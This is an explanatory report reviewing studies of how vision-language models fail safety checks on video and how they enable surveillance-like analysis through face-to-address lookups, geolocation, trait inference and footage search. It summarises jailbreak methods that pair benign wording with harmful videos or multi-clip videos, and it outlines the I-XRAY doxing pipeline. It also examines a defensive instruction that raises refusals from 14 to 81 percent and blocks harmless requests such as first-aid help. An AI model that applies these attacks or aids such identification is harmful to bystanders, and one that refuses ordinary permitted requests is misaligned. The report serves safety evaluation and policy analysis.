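All 24 models gave harmful answers more often to benign queries than to harmful ones. The average attack success rate was 67.2 percent for benign queries and 39.1 percent for harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful queries | Benign queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Average of 7 commercial models | 17.6% | 46.7% |
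| Average of 17 open models | 48.0% | 75.6% |

The GPT-4o version tested was from November 2024, just before ChatGPT users got camera sharing. It refused most of the plainly harmful requests about a video but gave harmful answers to more than two in five of the benign ones. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's API, so the results don't reflect any extra filters in the ChatGPT app. Advanced Voice may also have run on a different version of the model.

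Some of the "harmful" answers are fairly mild. One of the 13 categories covers legal, medical and financial advice that no qualified person has reviewed, which many people would want from an assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 56 of the 96 harmful queries in this category and on only 33 of the other 1,036. Excluding this category, its failure rates would be 3.2 percent for harmful queries and 18.8 percent for benign ones. The model would look safer overall, but the relative effect of the wording would be even larger.

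The gap was especially large for privacy, a category that includes stalking, identity theft and collecting someone's personal data without permission. GPT-4o's rate in this category was 5.2 percent with harmful queries and 58.3 percent with benign ones.

Mistakes by the judge don't explain the gap. The judge flagged 12.3 percent of the answers that people considered safe and missed 5.8 percent of those they considered harmful. If the true share of harmful answers is p, the measured share should be

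0.942p + 0.123(1 − p).

A measured rate of 39.1 percent then corresponds to a true rate of about 33 percent, and 67.2 percent to about 67 percent, so the real gap may be slightly larger than reported. This assumes the judge is equally accurate for all models and both kinds of query, which isn't quite true. The judge flagged a third of the safe answers from LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model, so that model's high rates are less reliable.

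A later study, *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. It tested six open models with 5,020 videos from three collections, including Video-SafetyBench. Attack success averaged 35.8 percent with harmful queries and 48.3 percent with benign ones. Attacks succeeded more often with benign queries on five of the six models, but on MiniCPM-V-4.5 they succeeded more often with harmful ones (64.2 percent compared with 55.2 percent).

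Zhang and colleagues also asked the same questions without video. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 14.2 percent of the harmful queries and refused 77 percent. With the video added, they refused 53 percent. So even refusals that depend on the wording carry over only partly from text to video. The effect of adding video varied a lot between models, and MiniCPM-o-4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the video than without it. This comparison doesn't show whether a photograph would have weakened the refusals as much.

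### From one frame to 64

Liu and colleagues tested whether more video frames make a model less safe by giving four large models between 1 and 64 frames from each clip. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's attack success rate on benign queries rose from 66.9 percent with one frame to 77.2 percent with 64. LLaVA-Video-72B's rate on harmful queries rose from 52.0 to 72.0 percent.

LLaVA-Video-72B's result is the more worrying of the two, because the text contained the harmful aim every time and only the number of frames changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a single frame produced 87 percent of the 64-frame rate, so a developer who tested it with one still from each clip would have found most of the problem.

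One frame also carries less information than a clip. If the query refers to what someone does in the video and the frame shows the moment before, the model can't give a useful answer, harmful or not, and its response may be safe only because it lacks information. Some of the rise from 1 frame to 64 probably occurs because the model understands the question better. This is a real risk for users, but it doesn't mean that the model's refusals got weaker.

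Liu and colleagues also report that video had an average attack success rate "8.6% higher" than static images, but they don't say which models this covers or whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. It most likely comes from the experiment with four models, since that is where they compare one frame with several. The two units can give quite different figures. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate rose from 66.9 percent with one frame to 74.0 percent with the standard 16 frames, an increase of 7.1 points, or 10.6 percent. In either unit, the 8.6 figure is not an average for all 24 models, whereas the 28.1-point gap between query types is.

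### The same request as a picture and as a video

A better comparison would give the model the same information both times. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converted each of 972 harmful requests from an older image test into 24 formats. In the formats most relevant here, the text asks for instructions and a picture or short video supplies the harmful phrase.

The researchers calculated the attack success rate using only requests the model had understood. Suppose a model misunderstands 60 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 20 of the other 40. Its attack success rate is 20 percent across all requests, but 50 percent among those it understood. The second figure allows a fairer comparison when one format is harder for the model to understand than another.

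By this measure, only four of the ten models did worse with video than with images. The average rate across all ten was 31.4 percent for images and 24.7 percent for video.

| Model | Image and text | Video and text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 35.7% | 42.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 59.4% | 18.8% |

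MiniCPM-o-2.6 accounts for most of the difference between the averages. In the Video-SafetyBench tests, it had the highest rate of all 24 models on benign queries, at 86.5 percent. It can't be both the least safe model with video and a fairly safe one, so the videos and the scoring must have greatly affected these rates, and a developer could accurately quote either one.

Sound made more difference than movement for both Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of requests in text alone and 13.2 percent of requests with video. When a voice repeated the harmful phrase, the rate was 25.8 percent with video and 28.0 percent with a picture. A live assistant nearly always receives sound with the pictures, so a test with silent video leaves out an important part of the input.

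In another of the 24 formats, the model received the whole request as on-screen writing, with no other text. All four Gemini models did worse when the words appeared one after another in a video than when they were all in one picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 0.9 percent for the picture and 7.7 percent for the video. This is consistent with models finding it harder to recognise harm when the meaning is spread over several frames. The six open models understood too few of these videos for a meaningful result.

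Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison between formats in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*. They gave four open models the same frames both as separate images and as a video. The videos were up to eight seconds long and combined several short clips on one harmful theme, with the request written in the picture.

| Model | Frames as images | Same frames as video |
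|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 49.9% |

All four models did 14 to 26 points worse with video. The frames were the same, so missing information can't be the reason. One possible explanation is that models process video frames in less detail than photographs, as Gemini now does by default, and so miss signs of harm. Another is that the developers did more refusal training with images than with video.

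Kang and colleagues have a different explanation, that varied scenes make harm harder to recognise. When the harmful request was in plain text, the average rate across eight models rose from 56.7 percent with one clip to 64.6 percent with four. Four models accounted for most of the rise, while the rates for Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-Video-7B barely changed.

A further experiment was supposed to show that variety mattered more than length, but its results are hard to interpret. Rates were much lower when the researchers repeated a single clip than when they added new ones, which fits their explanation. However, rates were also lower than when the same clip played only once. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rate was 64.0 percent when a clip played once and 45.4 percent when it played twice. Repeating a clip neither adds nor removes variety, so something else must have changed between the two set-ups. That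 change might also have affected the comparison between images and video.

### What this means for tests on photographs

The averages below show how much each change in the input altered the attack success rate.

| Study | Change | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful query to benign query, with video | 24 | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful query to benign query, with video | 6 | 35.8% | 48.3% |
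| Zhang and colleagues | Text alone to text with video, harmful query | 6 | 14.2% | 35.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Image to video | 10 | 31.4% | 24.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | Frames as images to the same frames as video | 4 | 47.4% | 66.1% |

Results are comparable only within a row, because the studies define a harmful answer differently. For example, Kang and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if the judge gives it the top rating of 5.

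Benign wording was riskier than harmful wording in 29 of 30 model tests. Video was riskier than images in only 8 of 14, and its average effect ranged from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 19. Wording is therefore the more reliable cause of failures, and still images are enough to test it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed on 66.9 percent of benign queries with a single frame but on only 41.3 percent of harmful queries with 16 frames, so a developer choosing between these two tests would learn more from the single-frame one.

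So an image test with benign wording might reveal much of the problem with video, but it has to be demanding. Liu and colleagues ran four existing image tests on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and got attack success rates of 11.6, 36.0, 40.8 and 66.9 percent. The highest came from MM-SafetyBench, in which pictures illustrate the harmful part of each request. Nearly a quarter of its queries are milder requests for legal, medical or financial advice, which inflates the figure, but the range still shows that saying a model "passed an image safety test" means little without naming the test.

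A high failure rate on images is good reason to expect failures on video, but a low rate is weaker evidence that video is safe. If the results from Kang and colleagues hold more widely, a model could do well on a set of still images and considerably worse when the same images are shown as a video. A small video test using the frames a developer already has would show whether a given model does this.

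### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might give a harmful answer to a benign query because it hasn't understood the video. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked their six models, which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, to describe what was in each clip. The models were right 81 to 96 percent of the time, averaged over four features: whether the scene was indoors, whether there was a weapon, whether people were in physical contact, and how many people there were. Models that understood the clips better did not reliably give fewer harmful answers. InternVL3.5-8B was the most accurate, at 95.5 percent, but still gave harmful answers to 49.1 percent of benign queries.

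A model can count people and spot a weapon without knowing that a request is harmful. At least one of the prompts also told the model that the clip came from a collection of harmful content, which no ordinary user would do. A second, more convincing check used 300 videos to test whether each model could recognise the harmful aim that a video conveyed, and 90 percent of the answers at least partly matched the reference. These models apparently can work out what a video is about when asked, but often don't take that into account when the user asks for something else.

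The researchers then looked for signs of refusal inside the models. At each layer of its network, a model represents the input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Zhang and colleagues collected hidden states from text and image examples that the model had refused, and from others that it hadn't. They averaged each group and took the difference:

w = (average for refusals − average for the rest) ÷ length of that difference.

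This gives a direction, w, that points from "not refusing" towards "refusing". A new input's score is the dot product of its hidden state and w. A higher score means the input looks more like the ones the model refuses. The final score is the average over the four layers that best separated the two groups.

In all six models, a harmful query without a video scored higher on average than a benign query with a harmful video. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, the averages were 42.0 and 10.8. The harmful video often raised the score somewhat. Scores can only be compared within a model because the scale differs from model to model.

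The researchers found the direction without using any videos, but it still helps distinguish refusals from other answers to videos. In a pair of video answers where only one is a refusal, the refusal has the higher score 85 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. So text, images and video seem to share at least part of the same refusal mechanism, and video may just activate it too weakly. That would help developers, since strengthening an existing mechanism is probably easier than building a new one. But the scores only show that a stronger signal is correlated with refusal. To show that a weak signal causes harmful answers, the researchers would have had to strengthen it directly and see whether the model refused more often.

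### What an added instruction does to harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that required no retraining. They added an instruction telling the model to look at both the video and the question and to refuse if there was any realistic chance that answering could enable harm. With the instruction, the average attack success rate was 0.80 percent on half of the benign-query cases, compared with 48.33 percent on the full set without it. Adding eight worked examples lowered the rate to 0.09 percent.

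The instruction also worked on the full VA-SafetyBench, a collection of 5,832 cases with sound or video that supplied some of the 5,020 videos. With the instruction, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers in 0.14 percent of cases, compared with 0.34 and 3.56 percent for two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer.

Probably no one would want to use an assistant with this instruction. It tells the model to be "VERY cautious", to refuse when unsure, and never to give step-by-step guidance on any risky topic. With it, the average refusal rate rose from 14 to 81 percent. All the videos in the test were supposed to be harmful, so every refusal counted as a success, and a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the instruction on harmless videos. They did use XSTest, a set of text prompts designed to detect excessive refusals, but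 only to find the refusal direction.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that the instruction makes the model refuse an extra 5 percent of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, the instruction would prevent about 5 harmful answers and block about 500 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be justified to prevent help with a chemical weapon, but not to prevent unlicensed financial advice.

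Refusing harmless requests could be especially harmful in live guidance, which consists mostly of steps. One of the eight worked examples describes a video of someone opening a first aid kit, and the model answer is a refusal because the question paired with the video is harmful. Someone with a bleeding hand who points their phone at a first aid kit needs help. An assistant might learn to tell these cases apart, but only a test with harmless requests could show whether it had.

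Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results are more encouraging. With the instruction, it gave harmful answers in 0.28 percent of cases and refused only 37 percent. The judge classed nearly all its other responses as safe answers. Some of these may have been too vague to be useful, but the results suggest that a model can avoid harm without refusing most requests.

A milder instruction helped much less. Liu and colleagues told three large models to check the text and images and reject anything dangerous, illegal or malicious. On benign queries about videos, the rate fell from 74.0 to 60.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and only from 80.7 to 78.2 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-72B. The same instruction cut the rates by 39 to 70 percent on FigStep, an image test. The models differ from those in the V-DEAL study, so the wording may not be the only reason for the weaker effect. Still, a developer who had tried this instruction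 only on image tests such as FigStep would have overestimated its effect on video.

Kang and colleagues based a defence on the models' better results with images. Before a model received a video, it was shown one randomly chosen frame as a still image and classified it as safe or unsafe. Average attack success fell from 67.3 to 17.4 percent, and from 73.2 to 0.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a sensible way to apply image safety to video and needs little computation. But it has the usual weaknesses of checking individual frames, and the researchers don't report how many harmless videos it would block.

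### Newer models and live input

Most of these results are for models that developers have since replaced. The commercial models in Video-SafetyBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Pan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5, and Kang and colleagues included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were also more vulnerable to videos with more clips. None of the four studies covers a model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. Newer models may refuse far more reliably, so the rates above shouldn't be read as estimates for them. Increasing model size alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, since attack success on benign queries in the Qwen2.5-VL family was 68.7 percent for the smallest model and 74.0 percent for the largest.

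The nearest evidence for a 2026 model built for live use is still Han and colleagues' test of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on short recorded clips. MiniCPM-o-4.5, another 2026 model, can listen and speak at the same time, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on recordings too, with eight frames per clip.

None of the four studies used more than 64 frames, which is about a minute of video at Gemini's default rate. The rise between 1 and 64 frames might continue, level off or reverse in longer videos, where a brief harmful scene makes up a smaller part of the input. The clips are also unusually clear. Video-SafetyBench's reviewers made sure every video conveyed its harmful aim, whereas someone filming with a phone may catch the important object at the edge of a dark, shaky picture. A model might then miss the harm and answer anyway, or misinterpret the request and give a safe but useless answer.

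All four studies asked a model about a finished clip and scored its answer, so none tested a model that receives frames while talking with a user. Researchers could start by playing the existing clips through a live interface and asking the same questions aloud, some of them before the harmful part appears. A model that has already begun to help when the harmful part appears has to stop partway through its answer, and refusal rates from recorded clips don't measure whether models do this.

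## Demonstrations and tests of surveillance-like video analysis

Surveillance-like analysis means identifying or following people in footage, drawing conclusions about them, or searching footage for them. The harm it can do depends partly on whether the model refuses and partly on whether its answer is right. For example, a model that agrees to work out where a stranger lives but picks the wrong city does the stranger little harm.

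Surveillance-like analysis involves four abilities, and video improves some of them much more than others.

| Ability | What one still image allows | What longer video or a live feed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a person | Matching a clear face with photographs online | More chances of a clear view, and a name while the person is still nearby |
| Following a person | Comparing one picture with another | A record of where someone went and when |
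| Inferring traits and habits | Guesses about age, job or location | Routines, and more chances to catch a revealing detail |
| Searching footage | Finding something in that one picture | Finding a person or event in hours of footage that nobody has watched |

### Naming a stranger with camera glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students built a system that could find a stranger's name and home address from their face. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) describes how the students combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with several existing services. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program detected faces in the stream, according to PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person's Private Details* (2024). The system then searched for each face with a tool like PimEyes, which finds other pictures of the same face online and links to the pages they appear on.

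The students used the language model only at this stage, to read the text of those pages and work out the person's name, occupation and other details. With the name, they could find a home address, phone number and relatives on FastPeopleSearch, a site that collects public records. They could then use the phone number to look up part of the person's Social Security number on another site.

The language model automated the step between finding web pages and looking up an address, which the students say earlier methods couldn't do on their own. It never had to recognise a face, so it could have scored perfectly on a safety test that showed it a photograph and asked for a name, and this system would have worked the same way.

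The system worked on at least some people who didn't know about it. WBUR (2025) reported that a young man approached Kashif Hoda at a Harvard Square train stop, claimed to recognise him and mentioned his work. A month later, Hoda learned from a viral video how the man had identified him. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* also describes tests on unsuspecting people, and reports that the students were not releasing their code. Nguyen and Ardayfio don't report how many faces they tried or how often the name was right, so their demonstration video shows that such a system can work but gives little evidence about its error rate.

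Live video was convenient for this but not essential. The students point out that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well. Streaming saved them from photographing each person, and the quick result let them start a conversation before the train left.

### Following someone without a name

Someone who wants to know where a colleague goes at lunch already has the colleague's name, but needs a way to find that person in other footage.

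*ForeSea* (2026) describes a research system that answers questions about surveillance video. A user gives it a photograph of a person and a question in plain language. Existing tracking software picks out the people in the footage, and an existing matching program converts their pictures into lists of numbers that are similar when the pictures look alike. The system uses these numbers to find the pictures most like the photograph, then passes the matching footage to a vision-language model, which answers the question and gives the relevant times.

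OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to determine whether two photographs show the same person. In a system like ForeSea, the database does most of the comparing before the language model receives any input, so that refusal might never be triggered.

Long footage also makes mistakes more likely. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 people pass a camera in a day, and the software wrongly matches 1 percent of them with the person in the photograph. The user would get about 50 false matches and at most one correct one. Checking a second camera would help, but less than expected, because someone who looks like the target on one camera will probably do so on the next. The person harmed may therefore be someone the user was not looking for.

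*EgoPrivacy* (2025) found that models could also infer traits of the person wearing a camera from first-person video, with much of their attention on the wearer's hands. The researchers improved these inferences by linking the video with footage of the same people from other cameras. First-person video may therefore be less anonymous when other footage of the wearer exists.

### Working out where a picture was taken

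In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4V could usually identify only the city where a photo was taken, not a more precise location, and considered this somewhat reassuring. Newer models can often locate photos much more precisely.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 525 outdoor photographs from six regions of the world, excluding photographs with famous landmarks or anything that directly gave the location away. Its method has a model list the clues in a photograph, such as plants, buildings and road markings, and then narrow the location from a broad region to a point on the map. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of the photographs within a kilometre of the right spot and 58.5 percent within 25 kilometres. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0 and 48.4 percent.

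A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can hold thousands of homes. Someone who already knows what the victim's house or car looks like may still be able to find it within that area.

The method cost about 17 cents per photograph with Gemini 3 Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini. Divided by the success rates, these costs come to 67 and 69 cents for each photograph placed within a kilometre. A stalker wouldn't know which guesses were right but could afford to check many of them.

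An earlier test used photographs closer to the ones people post of themselves. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. Given three guesses, GPT-5 located 22.0 percent of them to within about 564 metres, the limit for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. With one guess, the reasoning models averaged 11.6 percent and did about twice as well as 268 people without special training. These results exclude Anthropic's Claude models because they so often gave no usable address. Models can evidently decline such questions, though the other developers had done little to make theirs do so.

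All of these results are for still images, so a developer can discover the problem without video. Video can also reveal the camera's route. *VidTAG* (2026) presents a specialist model that estimates a position for each frame and can draw the camera's path on a map. It chose the right city for about 95 percent of videos in a collection covering 166 cities. This figure isn't comparable to the ones for photographs, because choosing from 166 cities is much easier than pointing to a spot anywhere on Earth. Routes can reveal more than single locations, for example that someone returns to the same front door every evening.

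Some evidence suggests that longer input also helps general-purpose models. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 508 everyday videos, Qwen-VL-Max tried to name the district where each video's creator lived. If refusals count as misses, it was right about 28 percent of the time with full video, 20 percent with 15 evenly spaced frames and 14 percent with single frames. Another model in the study located people slightly better from single frames when it answered, so the benefit of full video is far from certain.

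Shi and colleagues also tested a defence in which software changes a few small details in a photograph before the user shares it, so that they point to a different place. This cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash located photographs to within a kilometre from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. It would be hard to do the same for a live feed, because the software would have to change a shop sign, for example, the same way from every angle before each frame reached the model.

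### Inferring traits and habits

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models are "superhuman" at inferring private traits from video, but their results support a weaker claim. They compared Qwen-VL-Max, which saw full videos, with 60 people who guessed the same traits, and they calculated the model's accuracy only on videos where it made a guess.

| Trait | Model's accuracy | Videos on which it declined to guess | People's accuracy |
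|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79.0% | 25.5% | 67.1% |
| Age group | 49.9% | 19.0% | 55.7% |
| Education | 35.7% | 29.0% | 38.0% |
| Marital status | 66.6% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Income | 18.4% | 26.2% | 22.8% |
| Location | 37.3% | 25.7% | 31.1% |
| Occupation | 35.1% | 24.5% | 29.9% |

This model did better than people on four traits and worse on three. People always guessed for every trait except location, while the model could skip hard videos. Beating people on every trait requires using different models for different traits, and some of those models declined to answer most of the time. The human guessers were also young (average age 23) and had no reason to be good at this task.

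Even a model no better than a person at analyzing video can threaten privacy, because it can work through thousands of videos, a task a person would find tedious. Testing accuracy on one clip at a time doesn't measure this risk, which comes from scale.

The videos in the study had a median length of under 26 seconds, too short to test how well a model learns someone's habits. That would take days of footage, which camera glasses may soon provide. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* cites a Financial Times report that Meta was developing a prototype with "super sensing", which would record sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. The wearer could ask where they had left something or what somebody had said. Meta has not announced plans to release the prototype.

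If such glasses took one picture every five seconds for 16 hours, they would collect 11,520 pictures. At the 70 tokens that Gemini uses by default for a video frame, that comes to

11,520 × 70 = 806,400 tokens.

A whole waking day would fit in a million-token window, and the user could ask about anyone the wearer had met.

### Searching hours of footage

Single images are less informative about searching than about any other ability. Camera companies already offer search to consumers. Amazon's Ring introduced plain-language search of doorbell recordings in 2024, and Google brought similar search to its home cameras with Gemini in 2025. Police suppliers have also worked with smart-glasses makers, but on face recognition rather than search. Biometric Update reports that Meta experimented with technology licensed from Rank One Computing, whose customers include the US Marshals Service.

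The best models look quite good at long video on the usual tests. LVBench consists of multiple-choice questions about videos that average over an hour. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Long-form video understanding and instruction following on LVBench (test)* listed 78.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8 for GPT-5 and 50.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models have since come out and may well do better.

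A high score on a video test doesn't necessarily mean that a model can search footage for a brief event. *Video-Index* (2026) measured what share of their accuracy models kept on 51 tests when the video was shuffled or cut. The median was 96 percent when the frames were in random order and 78 percent when models received only one continuous tenth of the video. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, which alone gives about 25 percent on four-option multiple-choice questions. Still, if a model can lose nine-tenths of the footage and keep most of its score, the test can't depend much on finding one brief event.

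*LongEgoRefer* (2026) presents a harder test, in which models must find a described object in long first-person video and mark when and where it appears. Scores range from 0 for no overlap with the correct answer to 100 for a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 7.89 when it had to work out the timing itself, and 43.54 with the help of Grounded SAM2, a tool for finding and tracking objects. The paper attributes the gap to timing, so GPT-5's main difficulty seems to have been finding the right moment.

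Imprecision about when events happen in a video gives people only limited protection from surveillance. A stalker or an employer doesn't need the exact start and end of an event, because an answer that is off by two minutes still narrows a day of footage to a few minutes that a person can easily watch.

### The cost of searching a day's footage

A camera that runs all day produces 86,400 seconds of video. At one frame per second and 70 tokens per frame, without sound, the total is

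86,400 × 70 = 6,048,000 tokens.

Google launched Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at $0.50 per million tokens of video, which gives

6.048 × $0.50 = $3.02.

The answer adds a fraction of a cent. Because the window holds only about four hours of silent video at this setting, the user would have to split the day into six parts. The high setting, which uses four times as many tokens, would cost about $12. Prices for newer models may be higher or lower, and the total changes in proportion.

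A guard who earned $15 an hour and watched at four times normal speed would cost $90 for the same day of footage. A shop with ten cameras that asked one question a day about all of them would spend roughly $900 a month. That may be too much for idle curiosity, but the shop could have the model describe the footage once and then search the descriptions, which costs almost nothing per question. If Google's agentic mode achieved its full claimed saving of 88 percent at the same price per token, a day of footage would cost about 36 cents.

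These calculations don't measure accuracy. A model that sees one frame per second could easily miss someone pocketing a phone. But price used to discourage people from searching footage on a whim, and it now offers bystanders very little protection.

### What refusing to name people prevents

Even if a model refused every request to name someone on live video, much as OpenAI's models nearly always did with photographs, it could still report on that person's movements and likely occupation. Without needing her name, it could tell the user that the woman in the green coat had left by the side door at 5:40, that she was probably a nurse, and that she had arrived at the same time the day before.

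A user who wants to identify someone in a video can upload one frame to a face-search site. Nguyen and Ardayfio's system did this, and used the language model only to read web pages. Developers could train a model to decline that task too, but a journalist's or recruiter's request to summarise ten web pages about one person would look much the same.

Refusals are still useful because building I-XRAY took two capable students, several services and some programming, whereas an assistant that answered "who is that?" would give the same ability to everyone who owned the glasses. Biometric Update reports that Meta responded to the demonstration by saying the same software would work with almost any camera. This is true, and the students said it too. Critics correctly answered that glasses are much less conspicuous than a raised phone, which is a reason to protect bystanders in the device as well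 as in the model.

People can ask PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch to remove their information, and the students published instructions for doing so. Removal blocks a step that the model's developer doesn't control, but it only helps people who know these services exist.

### Google's design for its glasses

Google's camera glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026. Izadi (2026) announced their privacy safeguards in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. When a wearer asks Gemini about the scene, the glasses are supposed to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. A light turns on when the wearer is taking a photograph or video to keep, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers the light or tampers with it. Google's app store bans apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification or for live-streaming to social media. The live-streaming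 ban would rule out a store app that streamed video as I-XRAY did.

In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) calls the redaction and tamper detection "design intentions" and advises readers to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Google has published no failure rates for either. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, Izadi also told CNN that Google has no plans to add facial recognition to the glasses. Google could change its plans, but this goes further than anything Meta has promised.

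Redacting faces is a stronger safeguard than a refusal, because no prompt can make a model describe a face it never received. Redaction should prevent the model from naming people and make some guesses about age or mood harder. It does much less to prevent following a person or searching for them, since clothes, height, a walking stick or a company badge remain visible. KSL reports that redaction doesn't apply to photographs and videos the wearer saves, so the wearer can later upload a saved picture to a face-search site.

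Missed faces add up over an encounter, much as failures do over a live session. If the software redacts a given face in 99 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that a bystander's face shows in at least one of 30 frames is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Redaction would probably fail most often in bad light or when someone turned their head, so Google would have to test whole encounters and count how many people appeared unredacted at least once.

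### Meta's position and the scrutiny it faces

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) says the recording light comes on when the wearer saves or streams photographs or video. The light stays off for AI features, including asking the AI about a picture. Meta says it instead takes steps such as "removing key identifiable information", but it doesn't define this information or report how reliably it removes it.

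Meta says it keeps the light off when someone asks the AI a question because people would stop noticing a light that blinked every time. This concern has some merit, but it leaves bystanders with no signal when the wearer asks the AI about them, which is when surveillance-like analysis would happen. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, give bystanders more warning because their hardware turns the light on whenever the camera is used.

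Meta's second-generation glasses already shut off the camera if someone covered the light. In July 2026 Meta said they would also do so if someone had tampered with or destroyed it (Fortune, 2026). Meta rejected a shutter sound, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that the phone app for Meta's smart glasses contained a dormant face recognition system called NameTag, which could turn a face into a numerical signature and compare it with profiles stored on the phone. More than 50 million phones had the app, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). A Meta spokesperson called the feature "purely exploratory". Meta removed the code a day after the report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Users never had access to NameTag,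 so there is no evidence of how well it worked or that it harmed anyone. But most of the software was already in place, so the main thing keeping face recognition out of the glasses was Meta's decision not to release it.

The company faces several investigations and lawsuits in the United States over the glasses, and the claims against it remain allegations. Biometric Update reports that the Texas attorney general is investigating whether the glasses unlawfully record people or collect biometric data, and that the American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other groups have asked Meta to abandon NameTag. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two senators are looking into allegations that Meta trains its AI on sensitive images captured without consent. One lawsuit now includes claims on behalf of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy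 Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. Another accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop face recognition for the glasses, according to Kimery (2026), *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned law enforcement from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The term means comparing people's faces or other bodily features with a database, at a distance and as events happen. The ban covers only the police and those acting for them, so it doesn't apply to a private person wearing camera glasses on a train.

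The Act's ban on "real-time" biometric identification also leaves out much of what vision-language models make easier. Searching yesterday's recordings isn't real-time, although the Act has other rules for identifying people in recorded footage. Searching for a man in a red jacket probably isn't biometric identification, because a jacket isn't part of his body. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but this is more relevant to face-search companies than to the makers of glasses.

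For private wearers, the more important law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers images of recognisable people and has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify them. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A camera worn in the street seems even less likely to qualify.

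In September 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that nobody may share or publish camera-glasses footage of recognisable people without their permission, as Quell (2026) reported in *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed*. It also advised hospitals, courthouses and religious buildings to ban the glasses. In Germany, the Hamburg authority has suggested that smart glasses might count as recording devices hidden in everyday objects, which German law could prohibit. In *Vragen van de leden Zwinkels en Straatman*, Dutch members of parliament Zwinkels and Straatman (2026) asked their government about that view and whether the wearer, the company or both are responsible for bystanders' data.

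The statements mostly concern filming and sharing. It is less clear how the law treats a wearer who asks an assistant one question about a stranger and keeps no picture. The company's servers may still process the stranger's image, so the GDPR could apply to the company even if it exempted the wearer. Either way, a bystander who never learns of the question is unlikely to complain.

### Blind users and bystanders

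The strongest argument for allowing a live camera to describe people is that it would help blind and low-vision users. Sighted people can see who has entered a room, whether a friend is smiling and whether a stranger is walking towards them. Blanket rules against describing people would deny blind and low-vision users this information.

Many of the benefits don't depend on faces, though. Meta's own example is a visually impaired person asking where in the room they left their keys. Reading signs, menus and medicine labels works just as well when the software has redacted everyone nearby. Redaction mainly stops users from learning people's expressions and recognising friends. These losses matter, and Google could reduce them by passing on a description such as "smiling" instead of the face.

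A recording light doesn't help blind bystanders who can't see it. Izadi suggested to CNN that glasses could alert a blind wearer when someone nearby is recording, but that would help only blind people who own such glasses.

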